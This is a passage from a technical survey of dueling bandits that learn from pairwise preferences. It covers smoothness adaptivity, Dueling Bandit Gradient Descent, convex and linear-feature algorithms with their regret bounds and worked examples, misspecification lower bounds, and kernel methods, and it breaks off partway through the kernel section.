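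The method also assumes a limit M on the curvature of the utility. Without it, a steep slope could be too short to show up in the cell averages. On an interval, the main bound for one setting applies only after about (8M/L + 1)^4.87 rounds, which is about 44,000 if M = L and about two billion if M = 10L.

The paper does not cover duels, but the same method should work for them under the linear link. The estimate uses only differences between neighbouring cells, and a learner can measure those directly by running duels between options from the two cells.

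### When the kind of smoothness is unknown

A learner may also be wrong about the form of the condition. A Hölder condition replaces the distance with the distance raised to a power α:

$$|u(x) - u(y)| \le L\cdot \mathrm{dist}(x,y)^{\alpha}$$

The Hölder condition, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|^α, is the Lipschitz condition when α = 1. With L = 1, a peak of height 0.1 must have a half-width of at least 0.1 when α = 1, but only 0.01 when α = 1/2. More peaks therefore fit in the same interval, which makes the problem harder. If the learner knows α, the best achievable regret on an interval after T rounds grows as T^((α+1)/(2α+1)).

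*Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* (Locatelli and Carpentier, 2018) proves that no single learner can reach the best rate for every smoothness α. To do well on smooth utilities, a learner has to quickly stop showing options from regions that look bad. On a rougher utility, one of those regions may contain a narrow peak that is better than anything the learner has seen, and a few showings are not enough to find it.

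Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, calculates the exact trade-off in growth rates on an interval. A learner that does not know α can choose a number m between 1/2 and 1, and its regret then grows like T to the power

$$\max\left(m,\; 1 - \frac{m\alpha}{\alpha+1}\right)$$

No learner can improve on this for one α without doing worse for another. The table gives the resulting regret for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

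| Learner | α = 1 | α = 1/2 | α = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows α | 10,000 | 31,600 | 100,000 |
| Does not know α, best possible at α = 1 | 10,000 | 46,400 | 158,000 |
| Does not know α, best possible at α = 1/2 | 31,600 | 31,600 | 126,000 |

All of these rates are sublinear, so not knowing α makes learning slower but not impossible. The algorithm that achieves them moves from a fine grid to a coarse one, the opposite of zooming. It runs on a fine grid for a short time, then repeatedly doubles the time and halves the number of cells. To avoid losing a good narrow region as the grid gets coarser, it adds one option for each earlier stage, which repeats a random choice from that stage.

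The conflict disappears if exploration carries no penalty. *On Adaptivity in Active Sequential Learning* (Locatelli, 2021) describes methods that recommend a single option at the end and perform almost as well without being given α as with it. With numerical rewards, a learner can also adapt to an unknown α if it knows the highest possible mean reward, because it can then tell whether the options it has found are close to the best. This knowledge doesn't help in duels, because their outcomes depend only on differences in utility, so a learner that knows the maximum still can't tell how far below it any option lies.

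## What does convexity add?

A set of options is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members, as an interval, a cube and a ball do. A utility on such a set is concave if

$$u\big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)y\big) \;\ge\; \lambda u(x) + (1-\lambda)u(y)$$

for any options x and y and any λ between 0 and 1. In words, a blend of two options is at least as good as the corresponding average of their utilities. Much of the literature minimises a cost f = −u instead, and this cost is convex exactly when the utility is concave.

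### Why a good option cannot hide

Concavity rules out the hidden-option case. The point halfway between the good option and any worthless one must have utility at least Δ/2, so the good option cannot be surrounded only by worthless ones.

Convexity also guarantees a minimum share of good options. Suppose the best and worst utilities differ by at most 1, and we shrink the whole set towards the best option until every length is ε times the original. Every option in this smaller copy has utility within ε of the best. In d dimensions the copy fills a share ε^d of the set, so the sampling method for common good options works with β = d. Its regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), the same as for a Lipschitz grid, but it doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. In ten dimensions, though, the guaranteed share of options within 0.1 of the best is only one in ten billion.

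Concavity also makes local comparisons informative about the whole set. If option x is Δ worse than the best option and a distance D from it, moving a small distance r straight towards the best option raises the utility by at least rΔ/D. An option with no better neighbour is therefore the best option overall. The learner doesn't know where the best option is, but it can compare nearby options and move in the direction that increases utility.

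### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

Yue and Joachims turned this into an algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (DBGD). It assumes a strictly concave utility, which has a single best option. Each round goes as follows.

1. Start from the current option w and draw a random direction e of length 1.
2. Let w duel the newcomer w + re, where r is a small comparison distance. If the newcomer lies outside the set, use the nearest option inside it.
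3. If the newcomer wins, move the current option a distance s in direction e, again staying inside the set. If it loses, stay at w.

A single duel is weak evidence of which setting is better. On the dial from 0 to 1 with utility −(x − 0.7)² and the linear link, setting 0.3 has utility −0.16 and setting 0.2 has utility −0.25, so 0.3 wins with probability (1 + 0.09)/2 = 0.545. If the learner repeats this duel n times and picks the majority winner, its chance of error is at most e^(−2n × 0.045²) by Hoeffding's inequality. This bound falls to 5% after about 740 duels.

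DBGD moves toward the newcomer every time the newcomer wins, and moves in the wrong direction are cancelled by moves in the right one over many rounds. With w = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the newcomer is 0.4 or 0.2 with equal probability. It wins 53.5% of its duels at 0.4 and 45.5% at 0.2. The learner therefore moves right in 26.75% of rounds and left in 22.75%, an average move of 0.04s to the right.

The same calculation works in d dimensions. Away from the edge of the set,

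$$\mathbb{E}[\text{move}] \;=\; \frac{s\,r}{d}\,\nabla \hat P(w)$$

where P̂ is the probability of beating the current option, averaged over a ball of radius r, and ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction and rate of steepest increase. The average move therefore follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the winning probability. In the example, the utility rises by 0.16 between 0.2 and 0.4, an average slope of 0.8. The winning probability rises half as fast, which gives 0.1 × 0.4 × s = 0.04s.

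### Choosing the comparison distance

If r is too small, the two options are nearly equal and the result of a duel is mostly noise. Reaching 95% confidence takes 740 duels when comparing 0.3 with 0.2, but about 91,000 when comparing 0.3 with 0.29.

If r is too large, the learner keeps showing options far from the best one even after it has found the right region. Smoothing can also move the peak. If utility peaks at 0.7 and falls with slope 1 to the left and slope 0.2 to the right, the smoothed peak is at 0.7 + 2r/3, or about 0.77 for r = 0.1.

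In the proof by Yue and Joachims, these two effects appear as two terms. Apart from a factor that tends to 1, the regret is at most

$$\frac{2Rd\sqrt{T}}{r} + 13\,rLT$$

where R is the radius of a ball containing the set and L is the Lipschitz constant of the preference gap. The terms are equal when r is proportional to T^(−1/4), and the bound is then 2√(26RdL) · T^(3/4). The extra factor is there because most link functions are S-shaped. Even with a concave utility, the probability of beating the current option is certain to be concave only among options at least as good as it.

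The dimension no longer appears in the exponent, which makes DBGD's rate better than the Lipschitz grid's in three or more dimensions. In the dial example, R = 1/2 and L = 0.7. For a million duels, the proof sets r to about 0.01 and s to 0.0005, and the bound is about 191,000. That is a poor guarantee, because a learner that always shows the starting point, 0.5, loses only 40,000.

The bound has to hold for every concave utility with the same R and L, and the algorithm does much better than the bound on this utility. The regret is about 15,000 by a rough calculation from the average move and its variance. About three quarters of that comes from random fluctuation around the best setting.

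### The web-search experiment

Yue and Joachims first tested DBGD on five concave utilities over a 50-dimensional ball. They plotted a comparison for two of these utilities, and on both, DBGD did about as well as a similar algorithm that received the exact winning probability instead of a random winner.

They then simulated a search engine with data from Microsoft Research. The training, validation and test sets each had 1,000 queries, with about 50 documents per query and a human relevance label for each document. A ranking rule gave weights to 367 features of a document and sorted the documents by their weighted sums, so the options were directions in a 367-dimensional space. The logistic link gave the probability that a simulated user preferred one ranking to another. The utility was ten times NDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are ordered and equals 1 for a perfect order.

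After ten million comparisons on the training queries, the best settings reached an NDCG@10 of 0.595, with an average of 0.584 over the whole run. The final models scored between 0.589 and 0.596, compared with 0.612 for a ranking support vector machine, a standard supervised method. The supervised method used relevance information about individual documents, while DBGD had only the winners of comparisons. With a difference of 0.017 in NDCG@10, the simulated user would prefer the supervised ranking about 54% of the time.

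However, the experiment does not test the theorem, because NDCG@10 is not concave and the set of options, a sphere, is not convex. NDCG@10 jumps whenever two documents swap places, and even smoothed versions of it have several local peaks. Yue and Joachims acknowledge all this. They reported NDCG@10 because calculating regret requires knowing the best option, which they could not find. The results suggest that local comparisons can work without concavity, at least for simulated users who all have the same preferences.

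### Faster learning with curvature

*Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) reduced the regret to order √(T log T) with stronger assumptions. The cost must be strongly convex (it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed quadratic) and smooth (it curves no more than another fixed quadratic). The dial example meets both conditions because its cost is quadratic. The link must have a positive slope that does not increase with distance from zero, as with the linear and logistic links.

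The algorithm also compares the current option with a random neighbour, but it moves by mirror descent, a form of gradient descent, with steps adapted to the boundary of the set. It chooses closer neighbours over time.

Near the best option, curvature reduces the regret added by a comparison at distance r from order r to order r². Strong convexity also corrects errors caused by noise more strongly, which reduces the regret due to noisy gradients from order √T/r to order (log T)/r². Choosing r to balance this term against the r²T that comparisons add over T rounds gives regret of order √(T log T).

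Kumagai states the bound as 4d√(CT log T) plus a constant, where C depends on the curvature, the link and the shape of the set. The last step of the proof seems to support 8d instead of 4d. With 8d, the bound for the dial is about 55,000 for a million duels, compared with 191,000 for DBGD.

No learner can guarantee regret much below √T, even on simple quadratics. Suppose the utility is either −(x − h)² or −(x + h)². The utility difference between x and y changes by only 4h|x − y| between the two cases, so a duel between them gives information of order h²(x − y)² about which case holds, while its regret is at least of order (x − y)². The learner therefore has to accept regret of order 1/h² to find out which utility is true. Otherwise it risks regret of order h² in every round. With h = T^(−1/4), the total regret is of order √T either way.

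Kumagai also proves a lower bound for the final recommendation, using a reduction from noisy numerical values to duels like the earlier one for rewards. For any learner in d dimensions, there is a utility for which the recommendation falls short of the best option by at least 0.004d/√(2T), once T is large enough. This carries over to regret because, with a concave utility, the average of all the options shown has at least as much utility as those options have on average, so a learner with low regret can recommend it. In one dimension, the resulting lower bound on regret for a million duels is only about 6.

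### A duel as a noisy gradient sign

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021), in *Dueling Convex Optimization*, use less information from each duel. They assume that the better option wins with probability 1/2 + ν, regardless of the size of the utility difference. The result of a duel can therefore indicate which way the utility rises, but not how steeply.

Their algorithm picks a random direction e and compares two options on opposite sides of the current one, w + re and w − re. If r is small, the better one is almost always on the side the gradient points towards. The average winning direction is therefore approximately parallel to the gradient, and its length is of order 1/√d whatever the gradient's size. The learner repeats each duel about 1/ν² times, up to logarithmic factors, to identify the better option reliably, and then takes a step of fixed length. It can't tell from the duels how close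 it is to the best option, so it also records the best point so far and compares each new point with it.

The algorithm gets within ε of the best utility after a number of duels proportional to 1/ε if the cost is smooth, or to log(1/ε) if it is also strongly convex. It is this fast because comparisons between nearly equal options remain informative. With ν = 0.045, settings 0.69 and 0.68 on the dial take about 740 duels to tell apart, the same as 0.3 and 0.2. Under the linear link, 0.69 beats 0.68 with probability only 0.50015, so reaching the same confidence takes about 67 million duels. A fixed ν seems doubtful for people, who tend to find nearly equal options hard to compare.

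The usual regret is also unsuitable here, because every option except the best one has a preference gap of ν, so a learner that gets very close to the best option still loses 2ν per duel. Saha and colleagues therefore measure the shortfall in utility and leave regret as an open question.

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, allow a much wider range of links. They describe a link by its degree p, the lowest power of the utility difference that appears after the constant 1/2 when the link is expanded around zero. The linear and logistic links have p = 1. With p = 3, a utility difference of 0.1 shifts the winning probability from 1/2 by only about 0.001 times a constant. The table omits logarithms and every constant except ε, p and T.

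| Source | Utility | Link | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Joachims | Strictly concave, Lipschitz | Smooth and S-shaped | Regret T^(3/4) |
| Kumagai | Strongly concave and smooth | Slope positive, not increasing away from zero | Regret √T |
| Saha and colleagues, 2021 | Concave and smooth | Better option wins with probability 1/2 + ν | Within ε after 1/ε duels |
| Saha and colleagues, 2021 | Strongly concave and smooth | Better option wins with probability 1/2 + ν | Within ε after log(1/ε) duels |
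| Saha and colleagues, 2025 | Concave and smooth | Degree p | Within ε after ε^(−4p) duels, or ε^(−3) for linear and logistic links |
| Saha and colleagues, 2025 | Strongly concave and smooth | Degree p | Within ε after ε^(−2p) duels |

The results in the last four rows are numbers of duels, not regret bounds. For concave and smooth utilities, the 2025 theorem guarantees only that the algorithm visits a good point at some time, and it doesn't identify that point. The strongly concave version returns a specific final point, so a learner can explore first and then show that point for the rest of the run. Balancing the two phases gives a total utility shortfall of order T^(2p/(2p+1)) over T duels, which is T^(2/3) for p = 1 and T^(6/7) for p = 3.

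### Utilities that change over time

All these guarantees assume a fixed utility. Saha and colleagues (2021) give an example in which learning is impossible if the utility varies and duels reveal only which option is better. Option B is better than A by 0.01 in 99% of rounds and worse by 1 in the remaining 1%, so A is slightly better on average. If B is worse by only 0.1 in those remaining rounds, B is better on average. B wins 99% of the duels in both cases, so the learner cannot tell the two cases apart.

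The linear link avoids this problem because the average winning probability reflects the average utility difference. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) studies costs that an adversary can change from round to round. It reduces the problem to standard gradient-based algorithms and bounds the loss measured in the cost itself. Some of its bounds compare the learner with the best fixed option, and others with a target that changes over time. The example above shows that a sublinear guarantee against the best fixed option requires duels whose odds depend on the size of the utility difference.

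### When the utility is not concave

When utility has several peaks, a local method can settle on one that isn't the highest. Suppose the dial has a peak of height 0.2 at setting 0.2 and another of height 0.3 at setting 0.8, with straight sides of slope 1 and utility 0 elsewhere. A learner that starts at 0.3 and compares nearby settings moves to 0.2, where every neighbour is worse. Staying there adds 0.1 regret per duel under the linear link, or 100,000 over a million duels. Sharma and colleagues point out more generally that convex methods are local and do not extend to arbitrary Lipschitz utilities. A Lipschitz method would find the higher peak because it searches the whole set.

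Restarting from several random points helps if a reasonable fraction of starting points lead to each peak, but in high dimensions only a tiny fraction may lead to the highest one. The learner also has to compare the resulting candidates.

A single peak isn't enough either. The bell-shaped utility e^(−50(x − 0.7)²) has its only peak at 0.7 but is almost flat far from it. Under the linear link, it takes about 430 billion duels to establish with 95% confidence that 0.2 is better than 0.1. Concavity prevents this because a concave utility can't be almost flat where it is far below its maximum.

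### How plausible is concavity for human preferences?

People often have an ideal amount of something, such as sugar in a drink, and like the result less the further they get from it. That makes a single peak plausible, but concavity also requires each further step away from the ideal to lower utility by at least as much as the one before. If a drink is already undrinkable, another spoonful of sugar may make hardly any difference, so the utility looks more like the bell curve.

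Assumptions about blends can also fail. Someone may like tea with milk and tea with lemon but dislike tea with both. Many sets of options, such as a catalogue of songs, have no natural blends. When the options are a machine's settings, concavity can depend on how its designer scales the controls.

If each user's utility is concave, averaging over users with different ideals creates no extra peaks under the linear link, because a sum of concave functions is concave.

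Duels can provide evidence against concavity. Suppose the middle of three evenly spaced settings duels one of the outer two, chosen with equal probability. For any symmetric, strictly increasing link, concavity requires the middle setting to win at least half of these duels. With the bell curve and settings 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, it wins only about 47% of them. One such triple is enough to reject concavity, but testing a few triples cannot establish that concavity holds everywhere.

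The studies here offer little direct evidence of what convexity adds. Yue and Joachims used simulated users whose utility was not concave, and Kumagai reports no experiment. Saha and colleagues call Kumagai's combination of assumptions "often impractical for modeling any real-world preference feedback". Their own results do not assume strong convexity in the general case, but they still require a smooth, convex cost function.

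## What if value depends on a few known features?

Suppose the learner knows d numbers about each option, such as the strength and sweetness of a coffee, and utility is a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$u(x) = \theta\cdot\phi(x) = \theta_1\phi_1(x) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(x)$$

The learner knows the feature vector φ(x) of every option but not the weights θ. The weights are the same for all options, so what it learns about them also applies to options it has never shown.

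A feature can be any function of an option. The dial utility −(x − 0.7)² equals −x² + 1.4x − 0.49, so apart from a constant it is linear in the two features x and x². The options also don't need neighbours or blends, so the model can apply to a catalogue of songs. (Kernels extend it to infinitely many features.)

### Inferring the utility of untried options

A coffee's utility might depend on its strength and sweetness, each between 0 and 1, with true weights of 0.6 and −0.2. Coffee A has features (0, 0), B has (1, 0) and C has (0, 1). Under the linear link, B beats A with probability 0.8 and C beats A with probability 0.4. After estimating these two probabilities, the learner can use them to work out both weights and rank every other coffee. For example, (1, 0.5) has utility 0.5 and (0.5, 0.5) has utility 0.2, so the first beats the second with probability 0.65, although the learner has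 shown neither.

A duel gives information only about the difference between two feature vectors:

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \rho\big(\theta\cdot[\phi(x) - \phi(y)]\big)$$

B and C differ by (1, −1), so duels between them show only that the first weight exceeds the second by 0.8. Weights of (0.8, 0) or (0.4, −0.4) would fit those duels equally well. Duels between A and (0.5, 0.5) show the sum of the weights, and the sum and difference together determine both weights. If all the coffees had the same price, the learner could never find the weight on price, but it wouldn't need that weight to compare them.

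Unrelated options also fit the model if each has its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for all others. Then d = K and the features don't help. The assumption is useful when d is much smaller than K, because the hidden option can then be in at most d of the K positions. This is because utility functions that are zero except at one option are linearly independent, and weighted sums of d features can produce at most d linearly independent functions.

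### Fitting the weights

Write z for the difference between the two feature vectors in a duel, and let o be 1 if the left-hand option wins and 0 if it loses. With the logistic link, Saha and Gopalan treat each duel as one observation in a logistic regression on z. The estimated weights θ̂ solve

$$\sum_{\text{duels}} \big(o - \rho(z\cdot\hat\theta)\big)\,z = 0$$

For each feature, this makes predicted and observed wins agree in total, with every duel weighted by the difference in that feature.

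The learner also needs to know how far to trust the estimate. Let V be the sum of the matrices zzᵀ over all duels so far. The estimated utility difference between two options whose features differ by z is then off by at most

$$\eta\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$$

with high probability, where the factor η is the same for all pairs. If A has met B 400 times and C 100 times, the square root is 0.05 for A and B, 0.10 for A and C, and 0.11 for B and C, which have never met. A duel between B and C would therefore be the most informative of the three.

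An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses pairs poorly. If it treats each pair as an arm and a win for the first option as a reward, it learns to show the best option against the worst, because the first option is most likely to win in that pair. Saha points out in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* that this gives linear regret.

### Regret that depends on the number of features

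Saha's simpler algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), works as follows.

1. Start with enough random duels to cover every direction in feature space.
2. Fit the weights to all duels so far.
3. Keep as candidates the available options that could still be the best, given the margins of error.
4. Show the two candidates whose utility difference is most uncertain, add the result and return to step 2.

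With high probability, the best option is a candidate in every round. Any other candidate is worse than the best option by at most twice the margin for that pair, and the pair shown has the largest margin. The average utility shortfall in a round is therefore at most twice the margin of the pair shown, and the duel reduces that margin.

After n duels in one direction, the square root in the margin is about 1/√n. If the learner divides T duels evenly between d directions, these square roots add up to about 2√(dT). The factor η is of order √d/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the relevant range. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is therefore of order d√T/κ, which does not depend on the number of options.

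η includes the factor √d because the margins must hold in all directions at once. If the learner has only K options, it needs margins only for the differences between them, and a factor of order √(log KT) is enough. However, this smaller factor requires that the choice of duels not depend on the results used in the same estimate. Saha's other algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel (Sta'D), sorts duels into stages to meet this condition. Its regret is of order √(dT log K)/κ, up to further logarithmic factors.

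Saha also proves a lower bound of order √(dT) for T ≥ d², using a reduction from rewards to duels. The reduction in the second section was exact only for the linear link. Saha's reduction uses rewards with Gumbel noise, which has a lopsided bell-shaped distribution. Each simulated duel goes to the option with the larger reward, so the winning probability is exactly logistic. The lower bound is still of order √(dT) if the learner shows more than two options per round and sees only which one won.

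In simulations with ten features and 50 options per round, both algorithms had lower regret than three earlier methods. Over 1,500 duels, the two algorithms' regret hardly changed as the number of options grew. These tests used linear utilities. In a few other tests, Saha replaced the weighted sum with a more flexible regression, and the algorithms still did better than the earlier methods on almost all utilities.

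The constants in the proofs are much less encouraging. If the weight vector has length 1, κ is only about 0.018. With ten features and a failure probability of 1%, the bound for MaxInP falls below the trivial bound only after about 90 million duels. The proof for Sta'D requires more than 100 billion random duels before the main part of the algorithm begins, so the simulations must have used far fewer.

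### Does the √(dT) bound cover infinite sets?

The √(dT) bound requires a finite set of options in every round. Saha's learner receives K options each round, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and is compared only with the best of those K. The distribution can cover an infinite set, but the learner never has to find the best option in that set.

If the learner can choose from infinitely many options, it can replace them with a fine grid. Saha and Asi (2024) recall in *DP-Dueling* that (3/r)^d + d points are enough to come within r of every point in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. With r = 1/T, rounding to the grid adds at most about 1 to the total regret, and the number of grid points K satisfies log K ≈ d log(3T). Substituting this into the regret bound √(dT log K) gives d√(T log T), so having infinitely many options increases the bound by a factor of about √d.

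For numerical rewards, that factor is unavoidable when the infinite set changes from round to round. *Tight Regret Bounds for Infinite-armed Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm with regret of order d√(T log T), up to factors of log log T, which matches the known lower bound. The paper does not cover duels, but the reduction from rewards suggests that duels are no easier.

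Saha and Asi study duels over a single fixed set, which may be infinite. Their algorithm compares a small core set of options, uses the results to estimate the utilities of all the others, and drops those that look bad. It also protects the privacy of the users who provide the preferences. Ignoring logarithms, its regret is of order d√T/κ plus a privacy term of order d⁶/κ at a standard level of protection. With ten features, the privacy term is larger until T reaches about 10^10, although Saha and Asi describe privacy as free when T is much larger than d.

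The bound holds for all weight vectors of bounded length, so the learner has a uniform guarantee on an infinite set. Without the privacy term and other constants, the bound is d√T, which is 10,000 for ten features and a million duels, compared with 316,000 for the Lipschitz grid in ten dimensions.

### When the model is slightly wrong

No real utility is exactly a weighted sum of a few features. Suppose instead that some weights predict the utility of every option to within ε:

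$$|u(x) - \theta\cdot\phi(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } x$$

A loss of order ε per round is then unavoidable, whatever the features are. If one hidden option is worth ε and the rest are worth nothing, weights of zero fit every value to within ε, so the features need not help the learner find it. In the worst case, the loss can be much larger. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved this for a learner that makes a sequence of decisions in a branching tree where only one endpoint has a reward. Even if the learner knows the whole tree and has features that predict future reward to within a small error, it may need a number of attempts exponential in d. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, adapted the argument to a single choice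 among many options.

The argument relies on high-dimensional spaces having room for many nearly perpendicular directions. A space with 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has at least a million if the angle between any two can be anywhere from about 70° to 110°. In general, d dimensions have room for at least about e^(dc²/8) directions whose pairwise cosines are at most c in absolute value. Random directions work because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

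In the hidden-option case, we can give each of a million options one of these directions as its feature vector, with length 1. If we set the weights to Δ times the good option's feature vector, the model predicts Δ for that option and between −Δ/3 and Δ/3 for every other option. Its error is at most Δ/3, whichever option is good. The features don't depend on which option is good, so they carry no information about where it is. If we allow a model error of ε = 0.1, the good option can be worth Δ = 0.3.

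Neither paper treats duels, but the counting argument from the second section still applies when the learner knows these features. Under the linear link,

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\ge\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{8\ln K}}\;\,T\left(1 - \frac{2T}{K}\right)$$

for some set of features and some position of the good option, as long as the hidden value, which is the factor before T, is at most 1. With 1,000 features, a million options, 10,000 duels and ε = 0.1, the learner loses at least 98% of a maximum of about 3,000. With few features the formula is weak. For a million options and d = 100, it gives a hidden value slightly below ε.

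### What a loss of ε√d buys

A learner that accepts a larger shortfall can avoid the exponential search. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, for any set of features, observing the utilities of about 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen options is enough. The learner fits the weights to these utilities by least squares and picks the option with the highest predicted utility. That option is at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) worse than the best.

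The √d comes from extrapolation. The prediction for an untried option is a weighted combination of the observed utilities, each of which can deviate from the linear model by up to ε. With the right choice of core options, these deviations shift the prediction by at most ε√(2d).

The table gives the number of utilities a learner must observe in the worst case with 1,000 features, even without noise.

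| Guaranteed shortfall | Observations |
|---|---|
| 2ε | at least 18 trillion |
| 3ε | at least 530,000 |
| 5ε | at least 74 |
| 91.5ε | 7,750 are enough |

The lower bounds drop steeply once the learner tolerates an error of a few times ε, but the proven method is only guaranteed to keep the error below about 91ε. Both results depend on √d in the same way, though their constants differ widely.

The method also works with duels under the linear link, although the paper doesn't cover them. The learner compares every core option with the same reference and adds a constant feature to account for the reference's unknown utility. With ten features and ε = 0.01, about 55 core options and ten million duels are enough to find an option within about 0.21 of the best with 99% probability, no matter how many options there are.

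For numerical rewards, Lattimore and colleagues obtain regret of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log(KT)} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\;T\log T$$

The second term grows at least in proportion to T, so any fixed model error removes the guarantee of sublinear regret. The error does little harm if ε is below about 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million rounds.

This algorithm doesn't need ε as an input, but it requires a fixed set of options. When the set changes between rounds, as in Saha's problem, the version that Lattimore and colleagues analyse needs ε as an input. They also give an example in which a standard algorithm without their correction chooses the wrong option throughout the second half of the run.

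Predicting values accurately on average does not solve the problem. In the example with a million options, a model that predicts zero for all of them has a tiny average error because it is wrong about only one, the option the learner needs to find.

### Telling informative features from random ones

Du and colleagues argue that the hard cases are not pathological, since almost any random choice of features produces one. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, instead emphasize that random features contain no information about which option is good, yet with enough of them some weights will fit any hidden option closely. A small error is therefore evidence of useful features only if it is smaller than the error from the same number of random features.

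If one hidden option among a million is worth 1, about 11,000 random features can reach an error of 0.1. More generally, d random features can reach an error of ε for K options if ε√d is at least √(8 ln K), which is about 10.5 for a million options. Van Roy and Dong show that if ε√d is at most 0.01, a learner can find an option within 1/4 of the best in a number of trials that depends only on d and ε. With 100 features and ε = 0.001, about 2,800 noise-free trials are enough. Neither result covers values of ε√d between 0.01 and √(8 ln K).

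So the lower bound does not show that features chosen because they predict preferences well will fail. It also depends on the hidden-option case, which may be rare in practice. But a close fit is harder to rely on when there are more features. Du and colleagues note that features often come from the last layer of a neural network, where the number of features, d, is large. With 4,096 features, keeping ε√d below 0.01 requires predictions accurate to within about 0.00016 for every option.

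## What do kernels assume, and what do they buy?

A kernel lets a learner use infinitely many features, provided that most of them have little influence on utility. The learner specifies a function k(x, y), the kernel, which measures how strongly the utilities of options x and y are related, so it doesn't have to list the features. For any finite set of options, the table of kernel values must be a valid covariance matrix, meaning that no weighted sum of utilities has negative variance.

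The squared-exponential kernel is a common choice:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where r is the distance between x and y, and ℓ is the length scale. On the dial from 0 to 1 with ℓ = 0.2, two settings 0.1 apart have a kernel value of 0.88, and two settings 0.6 apart have a value of 0.01. Matérn kernels also fall with distance, but they have a second parameter, ν, for smoothness. A small ν allows rougher utilities. The linear model of the previous section is the special case k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y).

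### A random utility or a limited one

There are two ways to turn a kernel k into an assumption about utility. The first treats the utility function as a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of options have a joint normal distribution. Before any duel, each option's utility has mean 0, and the utilities of options x and y have covariance k(x, y). The learner then updates this distribution by Bayes' rule.

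The second treats the utility as fixed but limits its complexity. A kernel is a sum over features, usually infinitely many,

$$k(x,y) = \sum_m a_m\,\varphi_m(x)\,\varphi_m(y)$$

with positive numbers a_m that shrink towards zero. The kernel's function space contains the utilities of the form Σ w_m √a_m φ_m(x) for which the squared weights w_m² have a finite sum. The square root of that sum is the norm of the utility, and the assumption is that the norm is at most some number B. Later features usually vary faster across the options, so a jagged utility needs large weights and has a large norm.

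A norm bound limits how fast utility can change:

$$|u(x) - u(y)| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x) + k(y,y) - 2k(x,y)}$$

For the squared-exponential kernel, the right-hand side is at most Br/ℓ, so the utility is Lipschitz with constant B/ℓ. But the kernel assumes much more than Lipschitz continuity. Every function in its space is infinitely smooth, and none can have a peak with straight sides or a plateau that covers only part of the domain.

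A utility function also needs a large norm to hide a good option between bad ones. Suppose one setting of the dial has utility Δ and the settings 0.1 to its left and right have utility 0. With ℓ = 0.2, any utility function with these three values has a norm of at least 5.7Δ. If the two settings with utility 0 are only 0.01 away, the norm is at least 566Δ. A fixed bound B on the norm therefore limits Δ, much as a fixed Lipschitz constant does.

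*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) calls membership of a kernel's function space a very general assumption, because the usual kernels can approximate almost any continuous function. This is true, but the norm grows as the function gets harder to approximate, so a uniform guarantee needs an upper limit on B, just as it needs one on the Lipschitz constant.

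A function drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel has infinite norm in that kernel's RKHS with probability one, so a theorem that assumes a bound on this norm doesn't cover it.

### How one duel changes three estimates

Take the dial settings 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 0.2 and a Gaussian process with mean 0. If the learner could observe a noisy score y for setting s, its new estimate for any setting z would be

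$$\frac{k(z,s)}{k(s,s)+\sigma^2}\;y$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A duel gives only a winner. Suppose the user privately adds independent normal noise of variance σ² to each utility and picks the larger total. This gives a normal link instead of a logistic one, and it makes the update after a first duel exact. If x beats y, the new estimate for z is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{k(z,x) - k(z,y)}{\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(y,y)-2k(x,y)+2\sigma^2}}$$

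The table uses σ² = 0.5. All estimates start at 0.

| Setting | After a score of 1 at 0.3 | After 0.3 beats 0.9 | After the same duel, if the options are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.46 | −0.46 |

The estimate for setting 0.4 rises almost as much as the winner's, although the learner has never shown that setting. But one duel is weak evidence, so the standard deviation at 0.4 only falls from 1 to 0.92.

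The last column uses a kernel that equals 1 if x and y are the same option and 0 otherwise. This kernel is valid, but it treats different options as unrelated. A single hidden option of value Δ has norm Δ under this kernel, wherever the option is, so a norm bound of B = 1 allows every hidden-option case with Δ ≤ 1. Using a kernel therefore doesn't guarantee anything until we know which options it relates.

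After several duels, there is no such simple formula. Bayesian methods usually replace the exact distribution with a normal one centred on its peak. Methods that rely on a norm bound fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the norm. The best fit needs only one coefficient per duel, even though the function space may have infinitely many dimensions.

Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, set up this regression with a kernel on pairs of options:

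$$k^D\big((x,x'),(y,y')\big) = k(x,y) + k(x',y') - k(x,y') - k(x',y)$$

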